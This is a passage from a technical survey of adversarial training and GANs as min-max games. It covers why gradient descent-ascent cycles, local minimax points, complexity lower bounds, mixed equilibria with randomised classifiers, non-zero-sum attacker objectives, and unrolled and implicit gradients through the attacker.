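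How much this applies to full-size GANs depends on the data. The example relies on the real data occupying a thin subset of the input space, in this case a single point. For distributions that spread over the whole space, earlier work proved that training converges locally with small enough steps, under some further conditions. Photographs probably resemble the thin case, because almost every random setting of the pixels looks like noise. If the data form a thin layer with some thickness, b is large compared with a, so training may converge in theory but need impractically small steps. Several changes to the GAN objective, including penalties on the discriminator's gradient, remove the problem in this example.

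In practice, oscillation shows up as losses that rise and fall without a trend, and as samples that change character between checkpoints without improving. Another common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator covers only a small part of the data. For example, a GAN trained on handwritten digits might draw only ones and sevens. The Dirac-GAN can't reproduce this failure because it has only one data point. Mode collapse happens because the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to put every sample where the discriminator rates samples as most realistic, with no reward for variety. A discriminator that kept up would soon penalise this concentration, because the ideal discriminator rates a point below ½ wherever generated samples outnumber real ones. If the discriminator lags behind, the generator can move its samples to another digit just as the discriminator learns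 to reject the first, and so cycle between digits instead of covering them all.

A classifier can fail in the same way by learning to resist only the attacker's current φ. Its accuracy under that attack is then high, but a new attack still succeeds. Catastrophic overfitting has the same symptom but doesn't require such a cycle, since it also occurs when the attacker discards φ after each batch.

### A faster attacker

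If the trouble is that the attacker lags behind the classifier, the attacker could take larger steps than the classifier, or more of them. When steps are small, setting the attacker's step size σ to K times the classifier's step size λ has nearly the same effect as giving the attacker K steps for each classifier step. Researchers call this training on two time scales. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) works out which points it can reach.

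They argue that adversarial training and GANs are sequential games, so the right target isn't a saddle point. Their alternative is a local minimax point. There φ is a local maximum for the given θ, and θ is a local minimum of the loss after the attacker has made its best small adjustment. A point where both gradients vanish qualifies if f_φφ is negative definite, meaning that f curves downwards in every direction the attacker can move, and if

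f_θθ − f_θφ (f_φφ)⁻¹ f_φθ

is positive definite. The second term accounts for the attacker's response, so f itself may curve downwards in θ.

One of their examples is f(θ, φ) = −θ² + 5θφ − φ². The origin isn't a saddle point, because with φ fixed at 0 the classifier can lower the loss by moving θ in either direction. But the attacker's best reply to θ is φ = 2.5θ, which makes the loss 5.25θ². That is lowest at θ = 0, so the origin is still a solution when the attacker replies to the classifier. With simultaneous updates and λ = σ = 0.1, both eigenvalues of the update matrix have absolute value 1.1 and the pair diverges. Lowering only the classifier's step size, λ, to 0.01 reduces the absolute value to 0.917, so the pair converges to the origin, with the distance shrinking by about 8% per step on average.

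Jin and colleagues proved that as the ratio σ/λ goes to infinity, with very small steps, the stable points of descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where f_φφ has a zero eigenvalue. But for any finite ratio, some function has a local minimax point that isn't stable, and another has a stable point that is neither a local minimax nor a local maximin point.

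The degenerate cases include the one-number game and the Dirac-GAN, in which f_φφ is zero at the solution. For f = θφ with simultaneous updates, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + λσ) per step, which depends on the product of the step sizes and not on their ratio. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that two time scales didn't help the Dirac-GAN converge. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows more generally that two-time-scale descent-ascent may avoid local minimax points when f_φφ is degenerate.

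The guarantee is stronger if the attacker nearly maximizes the loss before each classifier step. Jin and colleagues considered an attacker that always comes within some shortfall s of the true maximum. If f and its gradient don't change too abruptly, the classifier then approaches a point where the robust loss F(θ) is nearly flat. The bound on the squared gradient of a smoothed version of F has one term that falls as 1/√T over T steps and another, proportional to s, that doesn't fall. This is the best theoretical argument for multi-step adversarial training, since PGD with many steps is meant to approximate such an attacker. However, nobody can measure s for a deep network, and the robust loss can still be high at a point where F is nearly flat.

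### What no first-order method can guarantee

Plain descent-ascent fails on θφ, but other first-order methods, which use only values and gradients of f, succeed. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then uses those gradients to step from the original point. With step sizes of 0.1, each iteration brings the pair (θ, φ) about 0.5% closer to the origin.

Hsieh and colleagues showed that small changes to the game can defeat this whole family. Consider f(θ, φ) = θφ + c(φ²/2 − φ⁴/4) with a small positive c. Under very small steps, θ² + φ² changes at the rate 2cφ²(1 − φ²). Near the origin this rate is positive and the pair moves outwards, while far from the origin the negative term dominates and the pair moves inwards. From any starting point except the origin, the pair ends up on a loop with a radius of about 1.15. The best classifier is θ = 0, because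 at any other θ the attacker can push the loss at least |θ| higher than it can at θ = 0, so training circles the best classifier indefinitely. Both gradients vanish only at the origin, which repels the pair and isn't a maximum for the attacker.

Hsieh and colleagues proved that, when step sizes shrink towards zero, a broad range of methods share the same attracting cycles. These methods include descent-ascent, extragradient, their alternating versions, and versions in which each player takes a fixed number of steps per round. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for a near-perfect attacker, because an attacker that takes, say, five steps per round makes less progress towards its maximum each round as the steps shrink.

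Other research studies how much computation any method would need. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved that finding even an approximate local solution is hard when f is neither convex in θ nor concave in φ. Their proof relied on constraints that make the attacker's permitted moves depend on θ. Adversarial training has no such constraint, since the perturbation budget is the same for every classifier.

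Two results from 2026 removed this limitation. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player's limits are independent of the other's choice. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method; computing a Nash equilibrium is the best-known example. A few months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved a lower bound that depends on no unproven conjecture. They counted queries, each of which reveals the value or the gradient of f at one point. With d the number of variables per player and τ the permitted error, their comparison is:

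| Problem | What a method can find | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising a nonconvex function | A nearly stationary point | At most of order 1/τ² |
| f convex in θ and concave in φ | A nearly optimal pair | Polynomial in d and log(1/τ) |
| f nonconvex in θ, concave in φ | A local solution | Polynomial in d and 1/τ |
| f neither convex in θ nor concave in φ | A nearly stationary point | Exponential in d or 1/τ in the worst case |

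A nearly stationary point requires only that, based on the gradient alone, neither player could gain more than τ by moving.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that this hardness is the fundamental reason GANs and adversarial training are difficult in practice. The evidence for this is weak, because the proofs use special functions that encode logic circuits, and no one has shown that the loss of an image classifier resembles them. Simultaneous updates also diverge in the one-number game, whose solution is trivial to find, so updates can fail to converge even when the problem is easy. The theorems rule out a method that works efficiently for every smooth f, so any guarantee for classifiers must use some special property of classifiers.

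### Averages under alternating updates

When θ and φ circle a solution, their average over the steps is close to it. In the one-number game, the classifier's update is θ_new = θ − 0.1φ, so summing T updates gives an average φ of (θ_start − θ_end)/(0.1T). Alternating updates keep θ bounded, so from a start at (1, 0) the average of φ is at most about 20/T in size, or 0.02 after 1,000 steps. Simultaneous updates let θ grow exponentially unless the step size is about 1/√T or smaller, and with steps that small, the same calculation only bounds the average of φ by about 1/√T.

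Until recently, theorists had proved this advantage only for players who can choose any numbers. In matrix games, which are more realistic, each player spreads probability over a finite list of actions, and f = φᵀAθ is the expected loss. The usual measure of error is the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to its best reply. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) proved that the duality gap of the players' average strategies after T steps falls as 1/T if some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Without that condition, their proof requires starting close to an equilibrium. The known rate for simultaneous updates is 1/√T.

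Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026) removed both conditions in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* and checked the proof by computer. With the same step size σ for both players, the gap of the averages after T rounds is at most 15/(2σT) in every finite matrix game and from every starting point. This requires a small step size, at most κ/(2√2·L), where L bounds ‖A‖ and κ is no larger than the smallest nonzero probability that a certain equilibrium gives to an action. If κ = 0.01 and L = 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 212,000 rounds.

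Limits on what the players can choose don't stop the cycling, and only the averages of their strategies converge. Nan, Kroer and colleagues give an example with two actions per player. If each strategy is written as a deviation from equal probabilities, the payoff is four times that of the one-number game. When one player starts with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 and the other with equal ones, the gap of the current strategies never falls below 0.5 for any step size up to 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the gap of the averages is at most 0.0025 after 1,000 rounds.

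Averaging over training steps is less useful for deep networks. In a matrix game the loss is linear in each player's strategy, so playing the average strategy has the same expected loss as playing a random past strategy. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so averaging the weights from many training steps doesn't average the predictions.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that, under alternating updates, the current networks, rather than their averages, reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability. The theorem assumes that both players are two-layer networks with random Gaussian starting weights and smooth activation functions. The loss must be strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, with an interaction term that multiplies the two sets of outputs together. Adversarial training generally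 doesn't produce a loss of this form, because the attack network's output passes through all the layers of the classifier. The theorem also requires a hidden layer whose width grows roughly as n³/d, for n training examples with d inputs each. For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 280 billion units before constants and logarithmic factors.

Deep classifiers violate the other assumptions too. Their loss isn't convex in θ, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another, and it usually isn't concave in the perturbation. Most image networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, so their logits are piecewise linear in the pixels. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the logits, and hence convex in the perturbation on each linear piece. The attacker's maxima therefore tend to lie on the boundary of the budget or at the kinks between pieces,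 where Jin and colleagues' test on f_φφ doesn't apply. The kinks also break the smoothness that nearly all these theorems assume. Training on batches makes the gradients noisy, while the results for matrix games assume exact gradients. FGSM and PGD step along the sign of the gradient, so their steps don't get shorter as the gradient shrinks.

So no current theorem shows that alternating updates are better for a deep classifier. The evidence for them comes from experiments such as the universal-perturbation runs of Shafahi and colleagues, in which alternating training produced more robust networks than simultaneous training. The direction of this difference agrees with the theory, but we can't tell from the accuracy of the finished networks whether the players had been cycling.

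## Is there an equilibrium for training to reach?

A simple example is a classifier whose only input is the feature μy, where y = ±1 is the label and μ = 1. It has one weight, w, and predicts the sign of w times the feature, so any positive w classifies every clean example correctly. The attacker can shift the feature by up to ε = 1.5. If w is positive, the attacker shifts the feature by 1.5 against the label, to −0.5y. Every prediction is then wrong, so the classifier's best reply is a negative w. If w is negative, the attacker shifts the feature the other way, to 2.5y, and the best reply is a positive w again.

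With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·w·x) for a feature value x, the weight closest to zero that removes all loss is −2 when x = −0.5y and 0.4 when x = 2.5y. If the classifier always replies with that weight, w alternates between −2 and 0.4 forever. The robust loss is 6 at w = −2 and 1.2 at w = 0.4. Its minimum is 1, at w = 0, where the classifier ignores the feature.

This game has a saddle point. If the attacker shifts the feature by exactly −y, the feature becomes 0 for both classes and no weight does better than w = 0. At w = 0, no perturbation changes the loss. Best replies don't reach this saddle point because the attacker uses the whole budget against any nonzero w. Starting at w = 0 doesn't help if the attacker uses FGSM, because the gradient is zero there. FGSM then leaves the feature at y, and the classifier's best reply is w = 1.

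Small steps work much better than fitting the classifier fully to each attack. Suppose the classifier takes one gradient step with λ = 0.01 after each attack. Then w falls by 0.005 whenever it is positive and rises by 0.025 whenever it is negative, so it ends up within 0.025 of zero. Each step lowers the robust loss until w is nearly zero, whereas fitting fully to the current attack does worse because the attacker then switches to a different one.

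### Robust and non-robust features

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for linear classifiers with many features. It assumes two classes and features that are independent given the label, where feature i has mean μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other. The classifier minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, so the attacker can cancel or reverse its average relation to the label. If both players give exact best responses, a non-robust feature with a positive weight in one round has a zero or negative weight in the next, and one with a negative weight has a zero or positive weight in the next.

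On its own, this would still allow the weights to shrink to zero while changing sign. Balcan and colleagues rule that out for a narrower class of data, with one robust feature that equals the label with probability p and many weak features with means between 0 and ε/2. The weights never converge if the variances are bounded and both the number of weak features and the penalty on the weights are large enough.

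Yet a pure equilibrium exists in every game that meets the first set of assumptions. The attacker uses the whole budget on the robust features and shifts each non-robust feature just enough to make its mean zero. All equilibria share the same classifier, which gives the non-robust features no weight. Minimising the worst-case loss directly also gives a classifier that ignores them. The worst perturbation has an exact formula, as in logistic regression, so one can substitute it into the loss and minimise over w.

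In a simulation with 2,000 features, p = 0.7 and ε = 0.02, alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Direct minimisation reached 70% on both, the accuracy that the single robust feature can provide. The gap also appeared with a linear classifier trained to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, where the independence assumption surely fails. With ε = 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% for direct minimisation and about 20% for alternating training.

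Those MNIST runs took five gradient steps on the classifier in each round. When Balcan and colleagues took only one, the two methods were about equally robust. Alternating training became about ten points less robust with two steps and almost twenty points less robust with three. The one-feature game behaves the same way, though Balcan and colleagues call the result surprising. The first step after an attack follows the gradient of the robust loss, and later steps increasingly fit the old attack. Multi-step adversarial training takes one classifier step per attack, so the theorem doesn't describe it well. The theorem better describes procedures that retrain the classifier in every round, as Hamm and Mehra did for 80 rounds on MNIST.

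### Games without a pure equilibrium

Other games have no saddle point. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a game with data at three points on a line. Half the examples have label −1 and lie at 0. The rest have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. The learner can choose between two classifiers, one that predicts +1 to the left of −0.5 and one that predicts +1 to the right of 0.5.

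Each of them misclassifies a quarter of the clean examples and all of the attacked ones. The best attack on the left-hand classifier moves the points at 0 to −1, where the right-hand classifier gets them right. So training switches to the right-hand classifier, the attacker moves those points to 1 instead, and training switches back. The example depends on having only these two classifiers, since a classifier that always output +1 would have an error of one half under any attack.

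Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved much more generally that no pure equilibrium exists when the attacker is penalized for moving points. The penalty is either the share of points moved or the average distance moved, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the loss is the classification error, the classifier can be the sign of any continuous function, and every input can occur with either label.

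In the proof, the attacker moves only points near the decision boundary, because moving a point is worthwhile only if it changes the prediction. If the attacker's penalty depends on the share of points moved, the strip just inside each class's region then contains only points from the other class. The classifier's best response is to swap its predictions in that strip, and the original attack is then no longer the best one.

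A pure equilibrium can exist if the attacker faces no penalty for perturbing points. Pinot and colleagues show one for two bell-shaped classes on a line, where the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary and the boundary stays where it is. They consider this equilibrium trivial and the attacker unrealistic. But the attacker in ordinary adversarial training faces no penalty either, since PGD perturbs every image whether or not the prediction can change. The theorem assumes a penalty, so it doesn't cover ordinary adversarial training, although *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) cites it for the game without one. The three-point example is better evidence for that game, but it shows only that a pure equilibrium doesn't always exist.

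Pinot and colleagues' theorem implies that no single classifier is a best reply to its own best attack. This is narrower than their conclusion that adversarial training can never achieve a perfect defence. One classifier may still have a lower worst-case loss than all the others.

### Randomised classifiers

A classifier can also pick one of several networks at random for each input. The attacker knows the networks and their probabilities but not which one will be used. In the three-point example, tossing a coin to choose between the two classifiers lowers the error under attack from 1 to 3/4, because any attack on the points at 0 now fails half the time. If the attacker also tosses a coin to decide whether to move those points left or right, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the two strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium. The two-by-two game in the first section also has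 a mixed equilibrium, in which choosing classifier A with probability 5/13 gives an expected loss of about 0.47 against either attack, compared with 0.7 for the better single classifier.

Meunier and colleagues proved that randomisation closes the gap between minimax and maximin in general. For any networks, the expected loss is linear in the probabilities each player assigns, so a classical minimax theorem applies. They assume that the loss is bounded, non-negative and upper semi-continuous in the input, meaning that it can jump up but not down at a limit point. The classification error of a two-class network with continuous activations meets these conditions. Under these assumptions, the attacker always has an optimal strategy, and for any tolerance, some mixture of classifiers comes within that tolerance of equilibrium.

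An exact equilibrium requires a best mixture of classifiers to exist. One exists if the list of classifiers is finite, or if the parameters lie in a closed, bounded set and the loss is lower semi-continuous in θ. Cross-entropy meets the second set of conditions when weights and pixels are bounded, but the classification error generally isn't lower semi-continuous.

Meunier and colleagues also show that a single classifier is enough to close the gap when the loss is convex in θ and θ ranges over a convex set. This covers the one-feature game but not deep networks, whose loss isn't convex in their weights. The attacker may still need to randomise when moving first, without seeing the classifier. The Adversarial Example Games framework studies this case. The attacker gains nothing from randomising against a known classifier, even a randomised one.

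How much randomisation helps real networks is unclear. Pinot and colleagues proved that if the attacker is penalised for perturbing inputs, then for any single classifier, some mixture of two does better, but the theorem doesn't bound the improvement. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one that is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. They approximated this on CIFAR-10 by training one network against PGD and a second on adversarial examples computed for the first, then choosing between them at random with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under a PGD attack at ε = 8/255, the mixture had 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

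The 55% accuracy is probably too high. If the first network in the mixture is as robust as the single network, an attacker could target only the first network and reduce expected accuracy to at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%, even if the second network never made a mistake. In a test that limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation to 0.8, the same calculation gives at most 48%, but the reported accuracy was 53%. So the experiments apparently didn't use the strongest available attacks.

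Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with adapted versions of the PGD variants in AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was a little over one percentage point higher than with a single network. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took about twelve times as long. The researchers kept the better of two runs for each setting and caution against drawing precise conclusions. A mixed-strategy equilibrium exists under mild assumptions, but nobody has shown that approaching it is worth the computation.

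### Is the game really zero-sum?

All this assumes that the attacker maximises the same quantity that the classifier minimises. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) dispute that in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The real objective for both players is the number of errors, which gradient methods can't optimise because it changes in jumps. Training therefore uses a surrogate, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Divided by log 2, cross-entropy is never smaller than the error, so the classifier can force errors down by minimising it. Maximising it is less useful to the attacker, because a high upper bound on the error doesn't imply that an error occurs.

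In their example, suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations of an input to a ten-class classifier. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09, and the others 0.10 each. The cross-entropy is 2.21, but the prediction is still correct. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, which causes an error with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and so fails to cause an error. With two classes, maximising cross-entropy can't conflict with causing an error, because cross-entropy then rises exactly when the wrong class gains on the correct one.

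The remedy is to give the attacker a different objective, the negative margin. For each wrong class j, this is the logit of class j minus the logit of the correct class. The attacker looks for the perturbation and the wrong class that maximise it. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if it isn't, no permitted perturbation does. This holds for any network if the attacker finds the exact maximum. The classifier still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting image, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

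In practice the attacker, which Robey and colleagues call BETA, runs a separate gradient ascent for each wrong class and keeps the best result. On CIFAR-10 this takes nine times as many gradient computations as a single PGD attack with the same number of steps. BETA-AT is adversarial training against this attacker. With an 18-layer residual network and ε = 8/255, they report the following accuracies, where "best" is the checkpoint chosen on held-out data and "last" is the end of training:

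| Training | Attacker steps | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| MART | 10 | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-AT | 10 | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT | 20 | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

APGD is the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack. With ten attacker steps, the best checkpoint trained with the new objective is no more robust than the best one trained with PGD, though its clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. The new objective's advantage is that robustness hardly declines by the end of training, whereas the PGD-trained network loses more than six points under 40-step PGD, although stopping early avoids most of that loss.

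Robey and colleagues attribute the decline, known as robust overfitting, to the surrogate. The experiment supports a connection, but the surrogate can't be the whole cause, because free training also uses a cross-entropy attacker and its accuracy under AutoAttack did not decline on Tiny-ImageNet.

They also claim that the surrogate voids all guarantees of robustness, which goes too far. If the largest cross-entropy within the budget is below log 2, the correct class always has a probability above one half, and no permitted perturbation causes an error. So the zero-sum game with an exact attacker still gives an upper bound on the worst-case error. The new formulation gives a bound that is at least as tight, because the cross-entropy at BETA's perturbation can't exceed the maximum within the budget.

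The case for the new objective is stronger in testing. On nine highly ranked robust networks, BETA with 30 steps and a single start came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, which takes 100 steps with restarts. But AutoAttack's own targeted attack, which also compares logits, did equally well or slightly better with the same 30 steps.

### Aiming only for a minimax point

Hamm and Mehra look for a minimax point instead of a saddle point. If f is continuous, and θ and φ each range over a closed, bounded set, the robust loss F(θ) is continuous and reaches its minimum, so a minimax point exists. This is true even if f is neither convex in θ nor concave in φ, and even if the game has no equilibrium.

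Without a saddle point, however, the players won't settle at the solution. In the two-by-two game, classifier B is the minimax choice, but a training method that treats the current attack as fixed switches back to A as soon as the attacker chooses Attack 1. One therefore has to find a good classifier by running a new, strong attack on each checkpoint and keeping the most robust one, since waiting for both players to stop won't identify it.

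Hamm and Mehra therefore warn that alternating the two players' steps isn't guaranteed to reach a minimax point unless that point is also a saddle point. The classifier can stay at B only if its updates account for the attacker answering A with Attack 2.

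## What does differentiating through the attacker add to the classifier's gradient?

An ordinary classifier update uses f_θ(θ, φ), the gradient of the loss with respect to θ with the attack φ held fixed, so it leaves out the attacker's response to the new θ. The total derivative includes this response by treating φ as a function of θ.

Suppose the attacker takes one plain gradient step, without signs or clipping:

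φ′ = φ + σ · f_φ(θ, φ).

A classifier that expects this step should minimise f(θ, φ′). A small change in θ affects that loss directly, and it also changes the attacker's gradient f_φ(θ, φ), which moves φ′. By the chain rule, the total derivative is the sum of the two effects:

df/dθ = f_θ(θ, φ′) + σ · f_θφ(θ, φ) · f_φ(θ, φ′).

The second part is the correction term. The matrix f_θφ has one row for each classifier parameter and one column for each attacker variable. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the attacker's gradient changes with one classifier parameter. Multiplying by σ gives the resulting shift in φ′, and multiplying by f_φ(θ, φ′) turns that shift into a change in the loss. The mixed derivatives are evaluated at the old φ, where the attacker computed its step, and the other two gradients at φ′.

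For a classifier with a million parameters and a perturbation of 784 pixels, the matrix f_θφ has 784 million entries. Training needs only the product of this matrix with a vector v. This Hessian-vector product equals the gradient in θ of the single number f_φ(θ, φ)·v, with v held constant, so software can compute it without storing the matrix.

### The sensitivity penalty

Hamm and Mehra obtain the correction by changing the loss. Their classifier minimises

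f(θ, φ) + (γ/2) · ‖f_φ(θ, φ)‖²

for a fixed φ. The gradient of this expression in θ is f_θ + γ · f_θφ · f_φ, which has the same form as the total derivative when γ = σ, and they state that the two coincide.

The added term is the sensitivity penalty. A gradient step of size σ raises the loss by about σ‖f_φ‖², so when f_φ is large, the attacker can raise the loss a lot with a small step. Training with the penalty allows a slightly higher loss under the current attack if the attacker's next step would then raise the loss by less.

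The choice of φ determines which changes the classifier becomes less sensitive to. If φ is a list of separate perturbations, f_φ contains the loss gradients with respect to the pixels, and the penalty resembles older methods that make a network less sensitive to its input. If φ is the weights of an attack network, the penalty covers only the image changes that small adjustments to those weights could produce, so the loss may still be steep in other directions.

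A small gradient doesn't guarantee robustness, since scaling up the logits can also make the gradient small. Training with the total derivative doesn't rule this out, because it favors a low loss after the attacker's step, whether the step failed because the classifier is robust or because the gradient was uninformative.

### Before or after the attacker's move

Whether the penalty reproduces the total derivative depends on where the classifier evaluates it. Suppose the attacker moves first, and the classifier then evaluates the penalised loss at φ′. With γ = σ, the gradient is

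f_θ(θ, φ′) + σ · f_θφ(θ, φ′) · f_φ(θ, φ′).

The only difference from the total derivative is that the mixed derivatives are evaluated at φ′ instead of φ. The distance between φ and φ′ is proportional to σ, and the formula multiplies the mixed derivatives by σ again, so the error is of order σ². Hamm and Mehra's formula for image perturbations likewise evaluates the mixed derivatives at the altered images.

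In their general algorithm as printed, however, both players use the values from the previous iteration. To see what this changes, expand the direct gradient around the old φ:

f_θ(θ, φ′) = f_θ(θ, φ) + σ · f_θφ(θ, φ) · f_φ(θ, φ) + terms of order σ².

Substituting this into the total derivative gives

df/dθ = f_θ(θ, φ) + 2σ · f_θφ(θ, φ) · f_φ(θ, φ) + terms of order σ².

At the old φ, the penalty with γ = σ thus supplies only half of the second-derivative term, and the full term requires γ = 2σ. The expansion also shows that an uncorrected classifier gets the same half if it updates after the attacker moves. To first order, then, the printed algorithm with γ = σ is equivalent to ordinary alternating descent-ascent without the correction.

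The earlier example f = −θ² + 5θφ − φ² makes this concrete. With θ = 1, φ = 0 and σ = 0.1, the attacker moves to φ′ = 0.5, and the possible gradients for the classifier are:

| Gradient | Value |
|---|---|
| No penalty, old φ | −2.0 |
| No penalty, after the attacker's move | 0.5 |
| Penalty with γ = σ, old φ | 0.5 |
| Penalty with γ = σ, after the attacker's move | 2.5 |
| Penalty with γ = 2σ, old φ | 3.0 |
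| Total derivative | 2.5 |

The minimax point is θ = 0, so the gradient at θ = 1 should be positive. Without a penalty, simultaneous updates move the classifier in the wrong direction.

The one-number game f = θφ shows the effect on convergence. What follows is an independent calculation, not a result from Hamm and Mehra. Since f_φ = θ, the penalty is γθ²/2, and the printed algorithm becomes

θ_new = θ − λ(φ + γθ)

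φ_new = φ + σθ.

The update matrix is [ 1 − λγ, −λ ; σ, 1 ], with determinant 1 − λ(γ − σ). As long as λγ² is less than 4σ, the eigenvalues are a complex conjugate pair, so the square of their absolute value equals the determinant. With λ = σ = 0.1, the results are:

| γ | Squared absolute value of the eigenvalues | Factor over 100 steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.64 | Spirals outwards |
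| σ = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Cycles |
| 2σ = 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.61 | Converges |

The loss after the attacker's step is θ(φ + σθ). Its gradient with respect to θ is φ + 2σθ, so γ = 2σ gives the total derivative exactly in this game. The quantity θ² + φ² + 0.2θφ then falls by exactly 1% at every step. Extragradient converges at almost the same rate here and needs no second derivatives.

The printed algorithm lists γ separately from σ, so it allows γ = 2σ. Only the derivation sets them equal. If the attacker moves before the classifier computes its gradient, γ = σ is enough, and in this game the updates are identical to those from using γ = 2σ and computing the classifier's gradient at the old φ. An implementation therefore has to match γ to the order of the updates.

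A larger γ would make the pair converge faster, since γ = 1 lowers the squared absolute value to 0.91, but the penalty would no longer represent the attacker's step. The larger γ wouldn't move the solution of this game, because the penalty's gradient has f_φ as a factor and so is zero wherever f_φ is zero. But when the perturbation budget stops the attacker while f_φ is still large, the penalty does shift the classifier's solution.

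### Several attacker steps

Now let the attacker take K steps from a starting point φ_0, with φ_{k+1} = φ_k + σ · f_φ(θ, φ_k). Write D_k for the matrix of derivatives dφ_k/dθ. If the starting point doesn't depend on θ, then D_0 = 0, and differentiating each step gives

D_{k+1} = (I + σ · f_φφ(θ, φ_k)) · D_k + σ · f_φθ(θ, φ_k).

The last term is the direct effect of θ on the newest step. The first term carries the effects on earlier steps forward, because the attacker computes each gradient at a point that those steps have already shifted. The total derivative after K steps is

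f_θ(θ, φ_K) + D_Kᵀ · f_φ(θ, φ_K),

where the superscript T denotes the transpose. For K = 1 this reduces to the earlier formula. Computing the correction by differentiating through the steps is known as unrolling.

In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021), Zuo, Liang and colleagues applied this recurrence to language models. Their attacker perturbs word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network, and each update to θ accounts for all K of the attacker's steps. A Stackelberg game has a leader and a follower, so they call the total derivative the Stackelberg gradient and the correction the "leader-follower interaction". They wanted to improve performance on unaltered text, and they kept K small so that the perturbations wouldn't become too strong.

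In the example f = −θ² + 5θφ − φ² with σ = 0.1, the recurrence is D_{k+1} = 0.8·D_k + 0.5. Its values are 0.5, 0.9, 1.22 and so on, approaching 2.5, which is the slope of the attacker's best reply, φ = 2.5θ.

### The implicit gradient

The limit of the recurrence has a formula of its own. At an unconstrained maximum φ*(θ), the attacker's gradient f_φ(θ, φ*(θ)) is zero. It stays zero as θ changes, so its derivative in θ is zero as well:

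f_φθ + f_φφ · dφ*/dθ = 0, and therefore dφ*/dθ = −(f_φφ)⁻¹ · f_φθ.

The implicit gradient depends only on the attacker's final position, not on the path it took to get there, but it requires f_φφ to be invertible. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) showed in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* how this gradient relates to unrolling. Near a maximum where f curves downwards in every direction, the inverse equals an infinite series whose k-th term is the effect of θ carried through k later attacker steps. Unrolling a finite number of steps adds up the first terms of this series.

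In practice the attacker stops before reaching φ*, and one can then estimate the gradient of the robust loss F(θ) by ignoring the correction, unrolling it, or evaluating the implicit gradient at the attacker's final position. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, compared these three estimates for problems in which both players share one objective. If the attacker ends at a distance e from the maximum, the error is of order e without the correction and of order e² with the implicit gradient. The unrolled error lies between these, and it becomes small relative to e only if D_K also converges. For plain gradient steps on a strongly concave function, the unrolled error is of order K·ρ^(2K), compared with ρ^K without the correction, where ρ is the factor by which each step shrinks the distance.

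For the same example at θ = 1, starting from φ_0 = 0, the gradient of the robust loss is 10.5, and the estimates are:

| Attacker steps | Correction ignored | Unrolled | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 10.50 |
| 5 | 6.40 | 9.16 | 10.50 |
| 10 | 9.16 | 10.36 | 10.50 |
| 20 | 10.36 | 10.50 | 10.50 |

The implicit gradient is exact here only because the function is quadratic. Unrolling K steps gives the same value as taking 2K steps and ignoring the correction. Ablin and colleagues proved this for least-squares problems.

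The most accurate estimate of F may not be the right one to train on. The unrolled gradient is exact for a classifier that will face this K-step attacker, while the implicit gradient applies to an attacker who reaches the maximum. Real attackers can take any number of steps, which favours the implicit gradient. But far from a maximum, the inverse of f_φφ can be large or have the wrong sign, and Shaban and colleagues point out that the resulting update may not even lower the loss.

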